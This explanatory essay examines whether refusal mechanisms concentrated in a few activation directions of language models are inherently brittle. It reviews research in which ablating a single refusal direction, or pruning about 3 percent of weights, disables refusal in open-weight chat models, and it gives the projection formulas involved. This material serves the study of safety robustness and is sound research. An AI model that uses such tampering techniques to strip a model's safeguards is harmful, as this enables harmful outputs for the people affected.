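# Whether Low-Dimensional Safety Mechanisms Are Inherently Brittle

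## The argument and the background it needs

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse requests for harmful help. In many of these models, refusal appears to depend on a very small part of the internal computation, perhaps a single direction among thousands. Several researchers have concluded more generally that when a safety behaviour depends on such a small part of a model, an attacker can easily find that part and remove it without breaking the model. They often add that safety will withstand attack only if training spreads it over many dimensions of the model.

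### How a model learns to refuse

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and the model learns whatever that text contains, including toxic language and insecure code.

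Models mostly learn to refuse in a later phase, post-training. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a polite refusal, and adjust the model's parameters until it imitates these examples. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) distinguishes this pure imitation from a variant whose examples include written reasoning before the decision, and from methods that learn from preferences. The best-known preference method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

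Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) explains that it starts from triples of a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, measured against a reference model. For safety, the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is the harmful text. Developers also devise attacks on their own models and train the models to refuse when attacked this way. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this adversarial training.

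OpenAI sets a model's initial behaviour with supervised training and refines it with reinforcement learning. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company used to train a refusal boundary, where models fully complied with requests on one side and refused those on the other. For GPT-5 it changed the reward to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so a safe, general answer to a doubtful request can score higher than a flat refusal. The debate about concentrated safety mostly concerns the older, simpler behaviour, in which a model either complies or declines.

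All of these methods grade text. Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that the training objectives don't constrain how a model arranges refusal internally, so nothing guarantees a backup if part of the arrangement fails. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that because refusal is learned, later updates or changes in prompting may disturb it.

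### Layers, activations and directions

A language model consists of a stack of layers. For every token it keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to that vector. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron transforms what the vector already holds. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. An activation, written *x*, is a point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is the length of the list.

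A direction in that space is an arrow *r* of length one. Multiplying *x* and *r* entry by entry and adding up the products gives *r·x*, the component of the activation along *r*. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) defines a linear representation as a direction that stands for a concept such as truthfulness or safety. Researchers typically find one by running two contrasting sets of prompts through the model and comparing the activations. For refusal, they usually estimate the direction with the difference in means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

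A difference between averages might only correlate with refusal. It counts as a refusal direction only if it also controls the behaviour. Removing it from the activations must suppress refusal of harmful requests, and adding it must make the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both tests to open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They caution that the name describes only the direction's function. The direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger", or it might have no simple meaning.

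A set of *k* independent directions spans a subspace of *k* dimensions, which contains every combination of them. One direction spans a line, and two span a plane. Roughly, a safety mechanism is low-dimensional when *k* is much smaller than *d*.

### Three channels through which refusal can fail

A model is open-weight when its developer publishes its parameters, called weights, as Meta did with its Llama models and Alibaba with Qwen. Anyone can then download the model, run it, inspect its activations and change it. Users of other models can only send and receive text through a company's interface, so the company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that anyone running a downloaded copy can easily switch off such filters, and that no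 developer can reliably recall the copies. Any remaining protection therefore has to be built into the weights.

Most people can attack a model only through its prompt. The attacker rewords a request, without changing the model itself, until the model answers something it would otherwise refuse. This requires only sending text and reading the reply (black-box access), though someone who has the weights can also use the model's internal quantities to search for effective wording (white-box access).

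The second channel is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on examples. It requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, which some companies sell for their hosted models. Providers of these services can screen the training data. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident, when a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose.

A direct edit changes the weights by calculation, without training on any harmful answers. Removing a refusal direction belongs to this third channel, as does altering activations while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues show that removing a direction from every activation is mathematically equivalent to a fixed change in the weights. Both methods require control over the model's internals, which ordinary users of a hosted model don't have. But *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) counts insider compromise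 and model theft among the realistic ways for an attacker to get the weights.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) groups fine-tuning and direct edits together as model tampering. It argues that testing a model with prompts alone gives only a lower bound on the worst it might do, because nobody can try every possible input.

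### The premises and the conclusions

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Safety behaviour occupies a small subspace of the model's activation space.
2. A small subspace is cheap to find.
3. An attacker can remove it and still have a useful model.

*First conclusion: concentrated safety is brittle.*

4. Spreading safety over more dimensions raises the cost of removing it.

*Second conclusion: robust safety must be high-dimensional.*

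Much of the reasoning up to the first conclusion appears in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They look for the smallest set of parts in a model that serve only safety. If there are few such parts, and the model stays useful without them, that may explain why its safeguards fail so easily. They also propose using the sparsity of these parts as a measure of brittleness, alongside the results of attacks. Wei and colleagues look for these parts in the weights, whereas Arditi and colleagues work with directions in activation space. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko treat dependence on a few components as a structural weakness, distinct from vulnerability to clever prompts. As a remedy, they want training to distribute safety more broadly through the model.

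Coalson and Hong give the clearest defence of premise 4, using a distinction from engineering. A system is fail-closed if it denies access when a part breaks, and fail-open if it lets everything through. They describe present refusal mechanisms as fail-open and argue that refusal should run through several independent pathways, any of which can trigger it alone.

One can accept some parts of this argument and reject others. Premise 3 assumes that safety and usefulness can be separated, but Wei and colleagues themselves point out how closely the two overlap. A model needs a good deal of general skill to refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, because it has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and compose a suitable reply. Premise 2 assumes that attackers can find a mechanism because it is small. But an attacker looks for a difference between the model's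 activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and a mechanism spread over many dimensions may well produce such a difference too.

The first conclusion is also easy to read too much into, because brittleness against direct edits is at most a hint of brittleness against prompting or fine-tuning. Someone who holds the weights can delete a subspace outright, but a person typing prompts has to find words that push the activations the right way, which may be much harder. Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing where the subspace is.

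The second conclusion is less well supported than the first. Spreading safety out may help, but other approaches may help too. A small mechanism might be hard to remove without damaging the model's ordinary abilities because those abilities also depend on it. Wei and colleagues seem to hope for this when they suggest integrating the regions that matter for safety with those that matter for usefulness. To conclude that safety must be spread out, the argument needs an extra premise, that no low-dimensional mechanism can be robust.

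"More dimensions" can also refer to different quantities. Premise 4 is about *k*, the number of dimensions that the safety mechanism occupies. Teo and colleagues appear to argue the opposite case, but they are counting *d*, the size of the whole activation space. They propose squeezing the activations into fewer dimensions because, on their account, a larger space represents abstract concepts more cleanly as single directions, which makes a model easier to steer out of its safety training. Coalson and Hong warn that even a model with several refusal features may stop refusing when it loses one of them, so a larger *k* protects a model only if the remaining directions are enough to produce a refusal.

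### Brittle, and inherently brittle

Any safeguard fails if an attacker puts in enough effort. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so practical defences can at best make the job "sufficiently onerous". Calling a mechanism brittle is therefore not very informative without specifying the channel an attacker uses and the resources they have.

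A workable definition of brittleness specifies an attack channel *c*, such as prompts or direct edits to the model, and a budget *B*, which can include computing time, training examples, number of attempts and expertise. Let *C(m, c)* be the minimum resources needed, through channel *c*, to make model *m* answer most harmful requests while keeping nearly all of its general ability. The safety mechanism of *m* is brittle for that channel and budget when *C(m, c) ≤ B*. The same model can therefore be brittle against direct edits but not against prompts. A successful attack gives an upper bound on *C*, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound, because a better attack might succeed with the same resources.

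The condition about general ability matters because an attacker who wrecks the model has gained little. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, counts a model as successfully tampered with only if its safeguards weaken and its capabilities largely survive. For each pairing of model and attack, it runs a search of 40 trials, which represents a bounded but fairly persistent attacker. It then keeps the most harmful outcome from the trials in which the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth of its original value.

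Yuan and colleagues use "brittle" in another sense, for refusals that depend on how openly a request states its purpose, so that a model refuses one wording of a question but answers another. They are criticizing where training has drawn the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests, and this criticism could apply to a mechanism of any dimension.

"Inherently" makes the claim much stronger. Low-dimensional mechanisms are inherently brittle, for a given channel and budget, if every such mechanism would be brittle however developers trained it. The weaker claim is that the mechanisms that current training produces are brittle. Wei and colleagues write of "inherent brittleness", but they tested only Llama 2 models, and such experiments bear directly only on the weaker claim. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* also suggests caution about the stronger claim, since it traces the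 concentration of refusal partly to safety datasets in which refusals keep opening with the same words. If that is right, different data might produce a different geometry.

The two claims also require different evidence. A single low-dimensional mechanism that was hard to remove through some channel would refute the inherent claim for that channel. Establishing the inherent claim requires an argument for why no training could do better, which a long list of broken models doesn't provide. Developers may be able to fix brittleness that comes from present training while keeping the mechanism small. If the brittleness is inherent, they have to spread the mechanism out or rely on another kind of protection.

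### Measuring attacks and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. The hard part is judging whether a response is harmful. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the response lacks the usual phrases of refusal, such as "I am sorry". This check is easy to run, but it counts gibberish as a success. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores, one from a search for refusal phrases and one from Llama Guard 2, a separate model that labels each response safe or unsafe. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores each response from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Rates from two papers are comparable only if the requests, the attack and the judge roughly match.

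Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining harmless requests. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measure both errors by having an automated judge label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The over-refusal rate is the probability that a model refuses a benign prompt, and the harmful compliance rate is the probability that it complies unsafely with a toxic one. Because automated judges can be unreliable on borderline answers, Al Hasan and Biswas use two from different model families.

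Measuring over-refusal requires benign prompts that sound sensitive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a common benchmark, contains 250 of these and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores refusals on the two groups separately.

Researchers have to report both the attack success rate and the over-refusal rate for a defence, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Training that punishes harmful answers can unintentionally push a model towards refusing everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes the trade-off in ordinary instruction tuning, where the step that lowers attack success also raises over-refusal. For this reason, Coalson and Hong include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in their training data. Companies now publish the two kinds of figure side by side,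 as OpenAI does in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic does in its system card for Claude Opus 5. A test of general ability is also needed, because neither rate would show whether a defence works by making the model less capable.

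## What it means for a safety mechanism to be low-dimensional

Researchers who call refusal low-dimensional may mean that it involves few directions in activation space, a low-rank change to the weights, a small share of neurons or parameters, or only the first few tokens of a reply. These measures can give different results for the same model. For example, a single direction can involve thousands of neurons, so refusal may look concentrated in terms of directions but widely spread in terms of neurons.

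### Directions in activation space

Premise 1 of the argument is about directions. If *μ₁* and *μ₀* are the average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, at the same layer and token position, the difference in means *v* and the direction *r* estimated from it are

*v = μ₁ − μ₀*, and *r = v / |v|*

Here *|v|* is the length of *v*, so *r* has length 1. If the averages were (5, 2, 1) and (1, −1, 1) in a model with only three dimensions, *v* would be (4, 3, 0), which has length 5, and *r* would be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

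Directional ablation subtracts from an activation *x* its component along *r*:

*x′ = x − r(r·x)*

For *x* = (3, 1, 2), *r·x* is 3, so ablation subtracts (2.4, 1.8, 0) and leaves (0.6, −0.8, 2). The result has no component along *r*, and the part of *x* perpendicular to *r* is unchanged. Arditi and colleagues apply this at every layer and token position so that later layers cannot reintroduce the direction.

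To remove several directions at once, one projects out the whole subspace that they span. If *q₁* to *q_k* have length 1, are orthogonal to each other and span that subspace, then

*x′ = x − q₁(q₁·x) − … − q_k(q_k·x)*

or *x − QQᵀx* in matrix notation, with the *q*'s as the columns of *Q*. Removing the original directions one after another gives the same result only if they are orthogonal. Take *r₁* = (1, 0), *r₂* = (0.8, 0.6) and the activation (1, 1). Removing *r₁* leaves (0, 1), and removing *r₂* from that leaves (−0.48, 0.64), which has a component along *r₁* again. Coalson and Hong avoid this by computing an orthogonal set that spans the same subspace before they project.

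The number of directions attributed to refusal depends on how they are counted. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) count the directions needed to control it. They define a behaviour's "steering dimensionality" as the size of the smallest subspace that can be used to reliably induce the behaviour by adding to the activations and suppress it by ablation, with little gain from further dimensions. In the two models they tested, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, refusal of harmful requests had a steering dimensionality of 1. But when they instructed the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In one model ablation had little effect on these refusals, and in the other it also made the replies incoherent. The claim that refusal is one-dimensional therefore holds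 at most for refusal of harmful requests.

A different count includes every direction that can control refusal, even those that control doesn't require. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) look for concept cones, which are sets of directions *λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N* with orthogonal *b*'s and no negative *λ*'s, where every direction in the set controls refusal. They exclude negative coefficients because these could make parts of the sum counteract each other. A model can have a steering dimensionality of 1 and still contain a cone of several dimensions. Wang and colleagues found that different estimation methods gave distinct directions that controlled refusal about equally well.

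The number of directions that change a behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the number of mechanisms behind it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, one can add orthogonal components to a steering vector and get the same behaviour. Ten directions that each suppress refusal may therefore all act on the same mechanism.

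### Ranks, parameters and neurons

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. In the weight change that Arditi and colleagues showed to be equivalent to ablation, each matrix *W* that writes to the model's running vector becomes

*W′ = W − r(rᵀW)*

Every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of *r*, so removing one activation direction amounts to a rank-one change in each of these matrices.

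A weight change that is low-rank in each matrix can still involve many directions across the model. Wei and colleagues found that they could disable refusal in a Llama 2 model by removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in its weight matrices. Each rank they remove is a component of the form *u(uᵀW)*, the same form as the matrix that Arditi and colleagues subtract. But Arditi and colleagues use the same direction *r* throughout the model, while Wei and colleagues compute a separate set of *u*'s for each matrix. In a model with 200 matrices, a rank-one change to each could therefore involve 200 different directions. A low-rank update that removes refusal, such as one made by fine-tuning with LoRA, shows that a small change to the weights is enough, but not that refusal occupied a small subspace before the change.

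Wei and colleagues also give a count by parameters, about 3 percent of the weights. They call these weights "neurons", a term that more commonly means units of a layer. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts components, which are larger than individual weights. In four models, the smallest sets of components that reproduced most or all of the effect of steering made up between 28 and 48 percent of the components upstream. That is a substantial share, even if all of them write to the same direction. In two of the models, the components outside the set could still steer refusal weakly by themselves, which suggests some redundancy.

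The number of neurons that carry a signal also depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the space so that an axis points along *r* turns a signal spread over every neuron into a single coordinate. The rotation doesn't change the number of directions.

### Tokens at the start of the reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call alignment shallow if safety training has changed the model's predictions mainly for the first few output tokens. To measure this, they compared chat models with their base models, token by token, over harmful answers to 330 requests. The predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than later on.

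Refusals also open in very similar ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, even though it has had no safety training. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

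The number of directions does not determine whether a mechanism is shallow in this sense. Many independent directions could influence the choice of the first token, and a single direction could act on every token of a long reply.

### Stable rank

Real activations are noisy, and noise gives almost any matrix of activations a high rank. Stable rank measures how far one direction dominates. To apply it to refusal, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* takes the activation for each harmful prompt, subtracts the average harmless activation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix *M*. The singular values of *M*, written *σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …*, measure how far the rows extend along each of a set of orthogonal directions. The stable rank is

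*sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²*

It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. As *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) points out, it varies continuously with the matrix, whereas a tiny change to the matrix can make the ordinary rank jump.

Suppose that each of 100 harmful prompts shifts the activation by 3 along a shared direction and by 1 along a direction of its own, with all these directions orthogonal. The matrix whose rows are these shifts has rank 100. Its squared singular values add up to 1,000 and the largest is 901, so its stable rank is 1,000/901, or about 1.11. The average of the rows is the difference-in-means vector. A large shift common to all the prompts brings the stable rank closer to 1, even when the prompts also differ along many other directions.

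Stable rank also links the geometry of refusal to how uniformly refusals begin. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* considers a matrix that records the first token of every refusal in a training set, with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary. It proves that the stable rank of this matrix is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token. The stable rank is therefore 1 if every refusal begins with the same token, and 4 if refusals begin with four different tokens equally often.

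Stable rank has two drawbacks as a measure of a safety mechanism. First, it depends on where it is measured. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) notes that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one can change its stable rank drastically, even though this loses no information. The layers of a model also transform activations, so a value at one layer may not carry over to another. Second, stable rank doesn't measure whether a direction affects the model's behavior. In the example of the 100 prompts, the stable rank would be 1.11 whether the individual directions had no effect on refusal or were each enough to trigger it.

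### Three small mechanisms

Three invented mechanisms show how far the counts can diverge from what an attacker would have to remove.

A safety mechanism can be spread over many neurons and still depend on a single direction. For example, a model might compute a refusal score *r·x* from its activations *x* and refuse when the score exceeds 0.5. The direction *r* has 1,000 equal entries of about 0.032, one per neuron. On a harmful prompt, every neuron also has the value 0.032, so each contributes 0.001 and the score is 1. Deleting ten neurons lowers the score only to 0.99, and stopping the refusal this way would require deleting at least half of them. Projecting *r* out of the activations brings the score to zero in one step.

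**(b) Three directions, all needed.** Three orthogonal directions each carry a signal between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on the prompt. The model refuses when the sum of the signals exceeds 2.5. With all three present, the sum is at least 2.7. Removing any one signal lowers the sum to at most 2.2, and the model complies. The signals occupy three dimensions, but an attacker has to remove only one and can choose which, so the extra dimensions, if anything, make the attack easier.

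**(c) Three redundant directions.** Three detectors read three orthogonal directions, and the model refuses if any reading exceeds 0.5. Three harmful prompts produce the readings (3, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). Every reading is at least 1, so the model still refuses all three prompts if an attacker removes any one or two of the directions. The directions are causally redundant, meaning that any one of them is enough to trigger refusal, so the attacker has to remove all three to prevent it.

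The mechanism in (c) also survives the removal of a better-chosen direction. If harmless prompts leave the detectors at zero, the difference in means points along the diagonal (1, 1, 1). Projecting that out turns (3, 1, 1) into about (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), and the first detector still fires. Removing any two directions would still leave refusal intact on at least one of the three prompts. Each prompt has one detector that responds to it most strongly. After the removal, the three readings on those detectors, one per prompt, still add up to at least 2, so at least one of them is 2/3 or more.

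However, this depends on the prompts activating the detectors in different proportions. If every harmful prompt gave (1, 1, 1), the difference in means would point along that same diagonal, and projecting it out would turn off all three detectors at once, even though each is sufficient on its own.

Current models seem closer to (b) than to (c). Coalson and Hong found that removing a single direction disabled refusal in all four models they checked, so they call any redundancy the other features provide "not functional".

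### Orthogonal directions and independent ones

In the invented mechanisms, removing one direction did not change the readings along the others. At a single layer, this is always true of orthogonal directions. If *r·v* = 0, then projecting *v* out of an activation *x* does not change *r·x*. But a model has many layers, and each computes non-linear functions of its input. A layer may read *v* and write to *r*, in which case removing *v* before that layer weakens the signal along *r* after it.

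Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, ablated each in turn, and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one reduced the other in the later layers, although the two were orthogonal.

They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions *λ* and *μ* meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer considered. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it measures how closely they point the same way. Because the criterion covers all these layers, it also captures indirect effects through the non-linear parts of the model.

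Wollschläger and colleagues added a penalty for violating this criterion to their search, and found several directions that nearly met it and still controlled refusal. Each new direction was less effective than the earlier ones, perhaps because the search had more constraints to satisfy, or because a model contains only a limited number of such directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together suppressed refusal more often, and ablating four or more suppressed it more often than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. These results are reasonable evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal.

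Representational independence is not evidence of causal redundancy, because it describes how directions relate to each other and leaves open how the model uses them. The three signals in (b) could be independent, so that removing one leaves the other two intact, yet losing any one of them would still stop refusal. To show redundancy, researchers have to remove directions and check that the model still refuses.

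### One input or all inputs

Whatever its internal structure, a safety mechanism must end in a choice between refusing and complying, and a single number can summarise that choice. As a quick test, Arditi and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal to get *P*, then compute the log-odds, *log(P / (1 − P))*. A positive value means that the model is more likely than not to begin its response with one of those tokens.

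This score is a function *f(x)* of the activation *x* at some layer. For any one input, the gradient *g* of *f* points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. A small step of length *ε* in the opposite direction lowers the score by about *ε|g|*. So unless the gradient is zero, moving along some single direction makes refusal less likely for that input, even if the mechanism occupies a thousand dimensions. Finding such a direction for one prompt therefore gives no information about how many dimensions the mechanism has.

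It matters whether the same direction works for every input. If the score is linear, *f(x) = w·x + b*, its gradient is *w* everywhere, so one direction is enough. If the score is non-linear, the best direction may change from one input to the next. In (c), projecting out the direction of the activation (3, 1, 1) turns off every detector on that prompt, but the same projection turns (1, 3, 1) into about (−0.91, 2.36, 0.36), and the model still refuses.

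*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) examines how far one direction carries over between eleven kinds of refusal, ranging from refusing help with crimes to declining incomplete questions or tasks beyond the model's abilities. The paper estimates a separate direction for each kind in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 in the one model for which the paper reports them.

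Adding any of the eleven directions to the activations nonetheless had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, as if all the directions acted on one shared mechanism, and the directions differed mostly in the style of refusal they produced. But several separate mechanisms could produce the same pattern, because the outcome is a single choice of whether to refuse. The results of adding a direction are therefore weak evidence about how many dimensions the mechanism has.

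Ablation separated the directions better. Joad and colleagues removed a direction from a model and measured the share of normally refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing. For directions estimated from a single kind of refusal, the share ranged from zero to 74 percent and was usually below 25 percent. For a single direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven kinds, it was 87, 70 and 81 percent in the three models. Removing one direction could therefore stop most refusals if that direction was estimated from a broad enough range of them, though some refusals remained in every model.

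## How concentrated refusal is in present models

According to premise 1, safety behaviour occupies a small subspace of a model's activation space. The evidence comes almost entirely from refusal in open-weight chat models. In most models tested, changing a single direction can switch refusal of harmful requests on or off. The claim that refusal occupies only one direction has less support, and at least one recent model, GPT-OSS-20B, doesn't fit the pattern.

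### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers had aligned the Qwen and Yi models by fine-tuning and the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models by preference optimisation, so the result doesn't depend on one style of training.

For each model, they computed many candidate directions, kept the one that worked best on a small set of prompts, and tested it on new prompts. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead, so the direction was necessary for refusal. It also appeared to be sufficient, because adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that the poses could strain the body.

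The log-odds of a refusal opening, the quick measure from the previous section, differed between models. With the direction removed, the average on harmful prompts ranged from −14.4 to −4.2, and even the highest value corresponds to only a 1.4 percent chance that the reply opens like a refusal. Results on harmless prompts were less consistent. Adding the direction gave an average of 7.7 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (near certainty) but only 0.13 in the 70-billion-parameter version (about a 53 percent chance), so the evidence for sufficiency is weak in one of the largest models. These scores also somewhat overstate the effect, because Arditi and colleagues chose each direction by its scores on the same prompts.

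Arditi and colleagues also made the removal permanent in the weights of six models and counted how many of 159 harmful requests each then answered. The three Qwen models answered 78 to 84 percent, compared with 7 to 10 percent before the change. The three Llama 2 models answered 61 to 80 percent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that software places before the user's message), but 4 to 23 percent with Llama 2's default prompt, which asks for safe and ethical answers. The same instructions made little difference in the two Qwen models tested with them.

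Llama 2 may therefore be able to refuse a harmful request by following an instruction, without using the removed direction. Wang and colleagues also found that refusal in general contexts was harder to control than refusal triggered by safety training. Refusal that depends on instructions offers little protection, since anyone who runs the model can leave the instructions out. Still, these findings suggest that the refusal direction controls a learned default and that models can also refuse in other ways.

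If the direction carried much besides refusal, removing it would damage the model. On most tests of knowledge and reasoning, scores changed by less than 1 percent on average, although the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 6.3 points on a set of mathematics problems. All 13 models also lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, and safety training might well change how a model answers those. Part of the loss probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions with fewer side effects in seven models, most of them newer, and removing those directions led to a loss on TruthfulQA that was about 40 percent smaller.

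Arditi and colleagues regard their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find a refusal direction. It therefore leaves open whether there are other such directions. Their method relies on several heuristics, and they warn that the finding may not hold for untested models, particularly larger and proprietary ones. They also consider each of their measures of model coherence flawed in some way.

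### Three percent of the weights

Wei and colleagues looked for where refusal is concentrated in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and to ordinary tasks, then removed the weights that mattered only for refusals. Removing less than 3 percent of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 percent. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to just over 0.5. This is a noticeable loss because guessing would score about 0.38, as three of the tests offer two options per question and three offer four.

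Removing ranks did less damage. After Wei and colleagues made one such change, the model's average score was 0.58. The model answered 71 percent of harmful requests under ordinary use and over 90 percent when they combined the change with other attacks.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3 percent is still roughly 200 million weights, and it includes only those that serve safety and little else. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for safety without sparing those that ordinary tasks need, the average score on those tasks fell to about 0.35, no better than guessing. Refusal evidently also depends on many weights that the model's other abilities use, so it involves more of the model than the 3 percent that can be removed separately.

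Information about harmfulness was also far more widespread than the parts that controlled refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in the smaller model, and more than half of the classifiers told harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy. But for the same loss of general ability, removing the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than removing the weights specific to safety.

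### Cones of up to five dimensions

Wollschläger and colleagues tested Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained directions to meet two conditions instead of averaging activations. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the replies to harmless ones. They then extended the search from single directions to concept cones, and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model.

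Wollschläger and colleagues checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and measuring how well removing each one suppressed refusal. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened faster in smaller models. They suggest that a larger activation space has room for more orthogonal refusal directions. Activations have 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 5,120 in the largest. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the cones became much less effective beyond four dimensions. Five is therefore the largest number of dimensions at which the search still found usable cones, though their quality was already falling, and it shouldn't be taken as the measured dimension of refusal.

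Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether the directions in a cone do different things, using the same Gemma model. They drew several directions from the four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. For comparison, they used a single direction, generated the same number of varied replies, and kept the best. Using several directions suppressed refusal more often when there were few attempts, but this advantage disappeared with many attempts. This is modest evidence that the directions complement each other.

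The search may also have been biased towards the mechanism that the difference-in-means direction already controls, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced with that direction. They acknowledge that the shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out that refusal depends on regions they didn't find.

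Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, also found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen2.5 and the newer Qwen 3 reasoning models, but leaves open how the subspaces found by different methods relate to each other. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares the activations behind refusals of harmful requests with those behind mistaken refusals, or over-refusals. The activations for harmful requests vary more along a single leading direction, while those for over-refusals need substantially more directions to account for 80 percent of their variation. Refusal may therefore be concentrated in a few directions only when the request is harmful.

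### Eleven kinds of refusal

The eleven kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues compared include several that don't concern harm. Six concern safety, content policy or professional advice. Two concern things a model can't do, such as tasks beyond its abilities or questions that treat it as a person, two concern incomplete or ambiguous questions, and the last is over-refusal. They mapped the directions in detail in Gemma 2, where the directions for safety and policy lay closer to one another than to those for missing abilities or missing information.

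To compare the effects of the eleven directions, Joad and colleagues assembled 200 prompts for each model. Half of the prompts called for a refusal and half did not, and the unmodified model refused half of each group. The researchers then added the directions one at a time. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, the model refused at least 88 percent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 85 percent of those it should answer. The share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5 and 53.5 percent, about where it started, because correct refusals and over-refusals rose by similar amounts. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete questions, which had a weaker effect in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen.

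Results this close to the ceiling can hide differences between directions, since a model that refuses nearly everything looks the same whichever direction caused the refusals. Smaller additions are more informative, and they followed much the same trade-off, although the directions for non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually.

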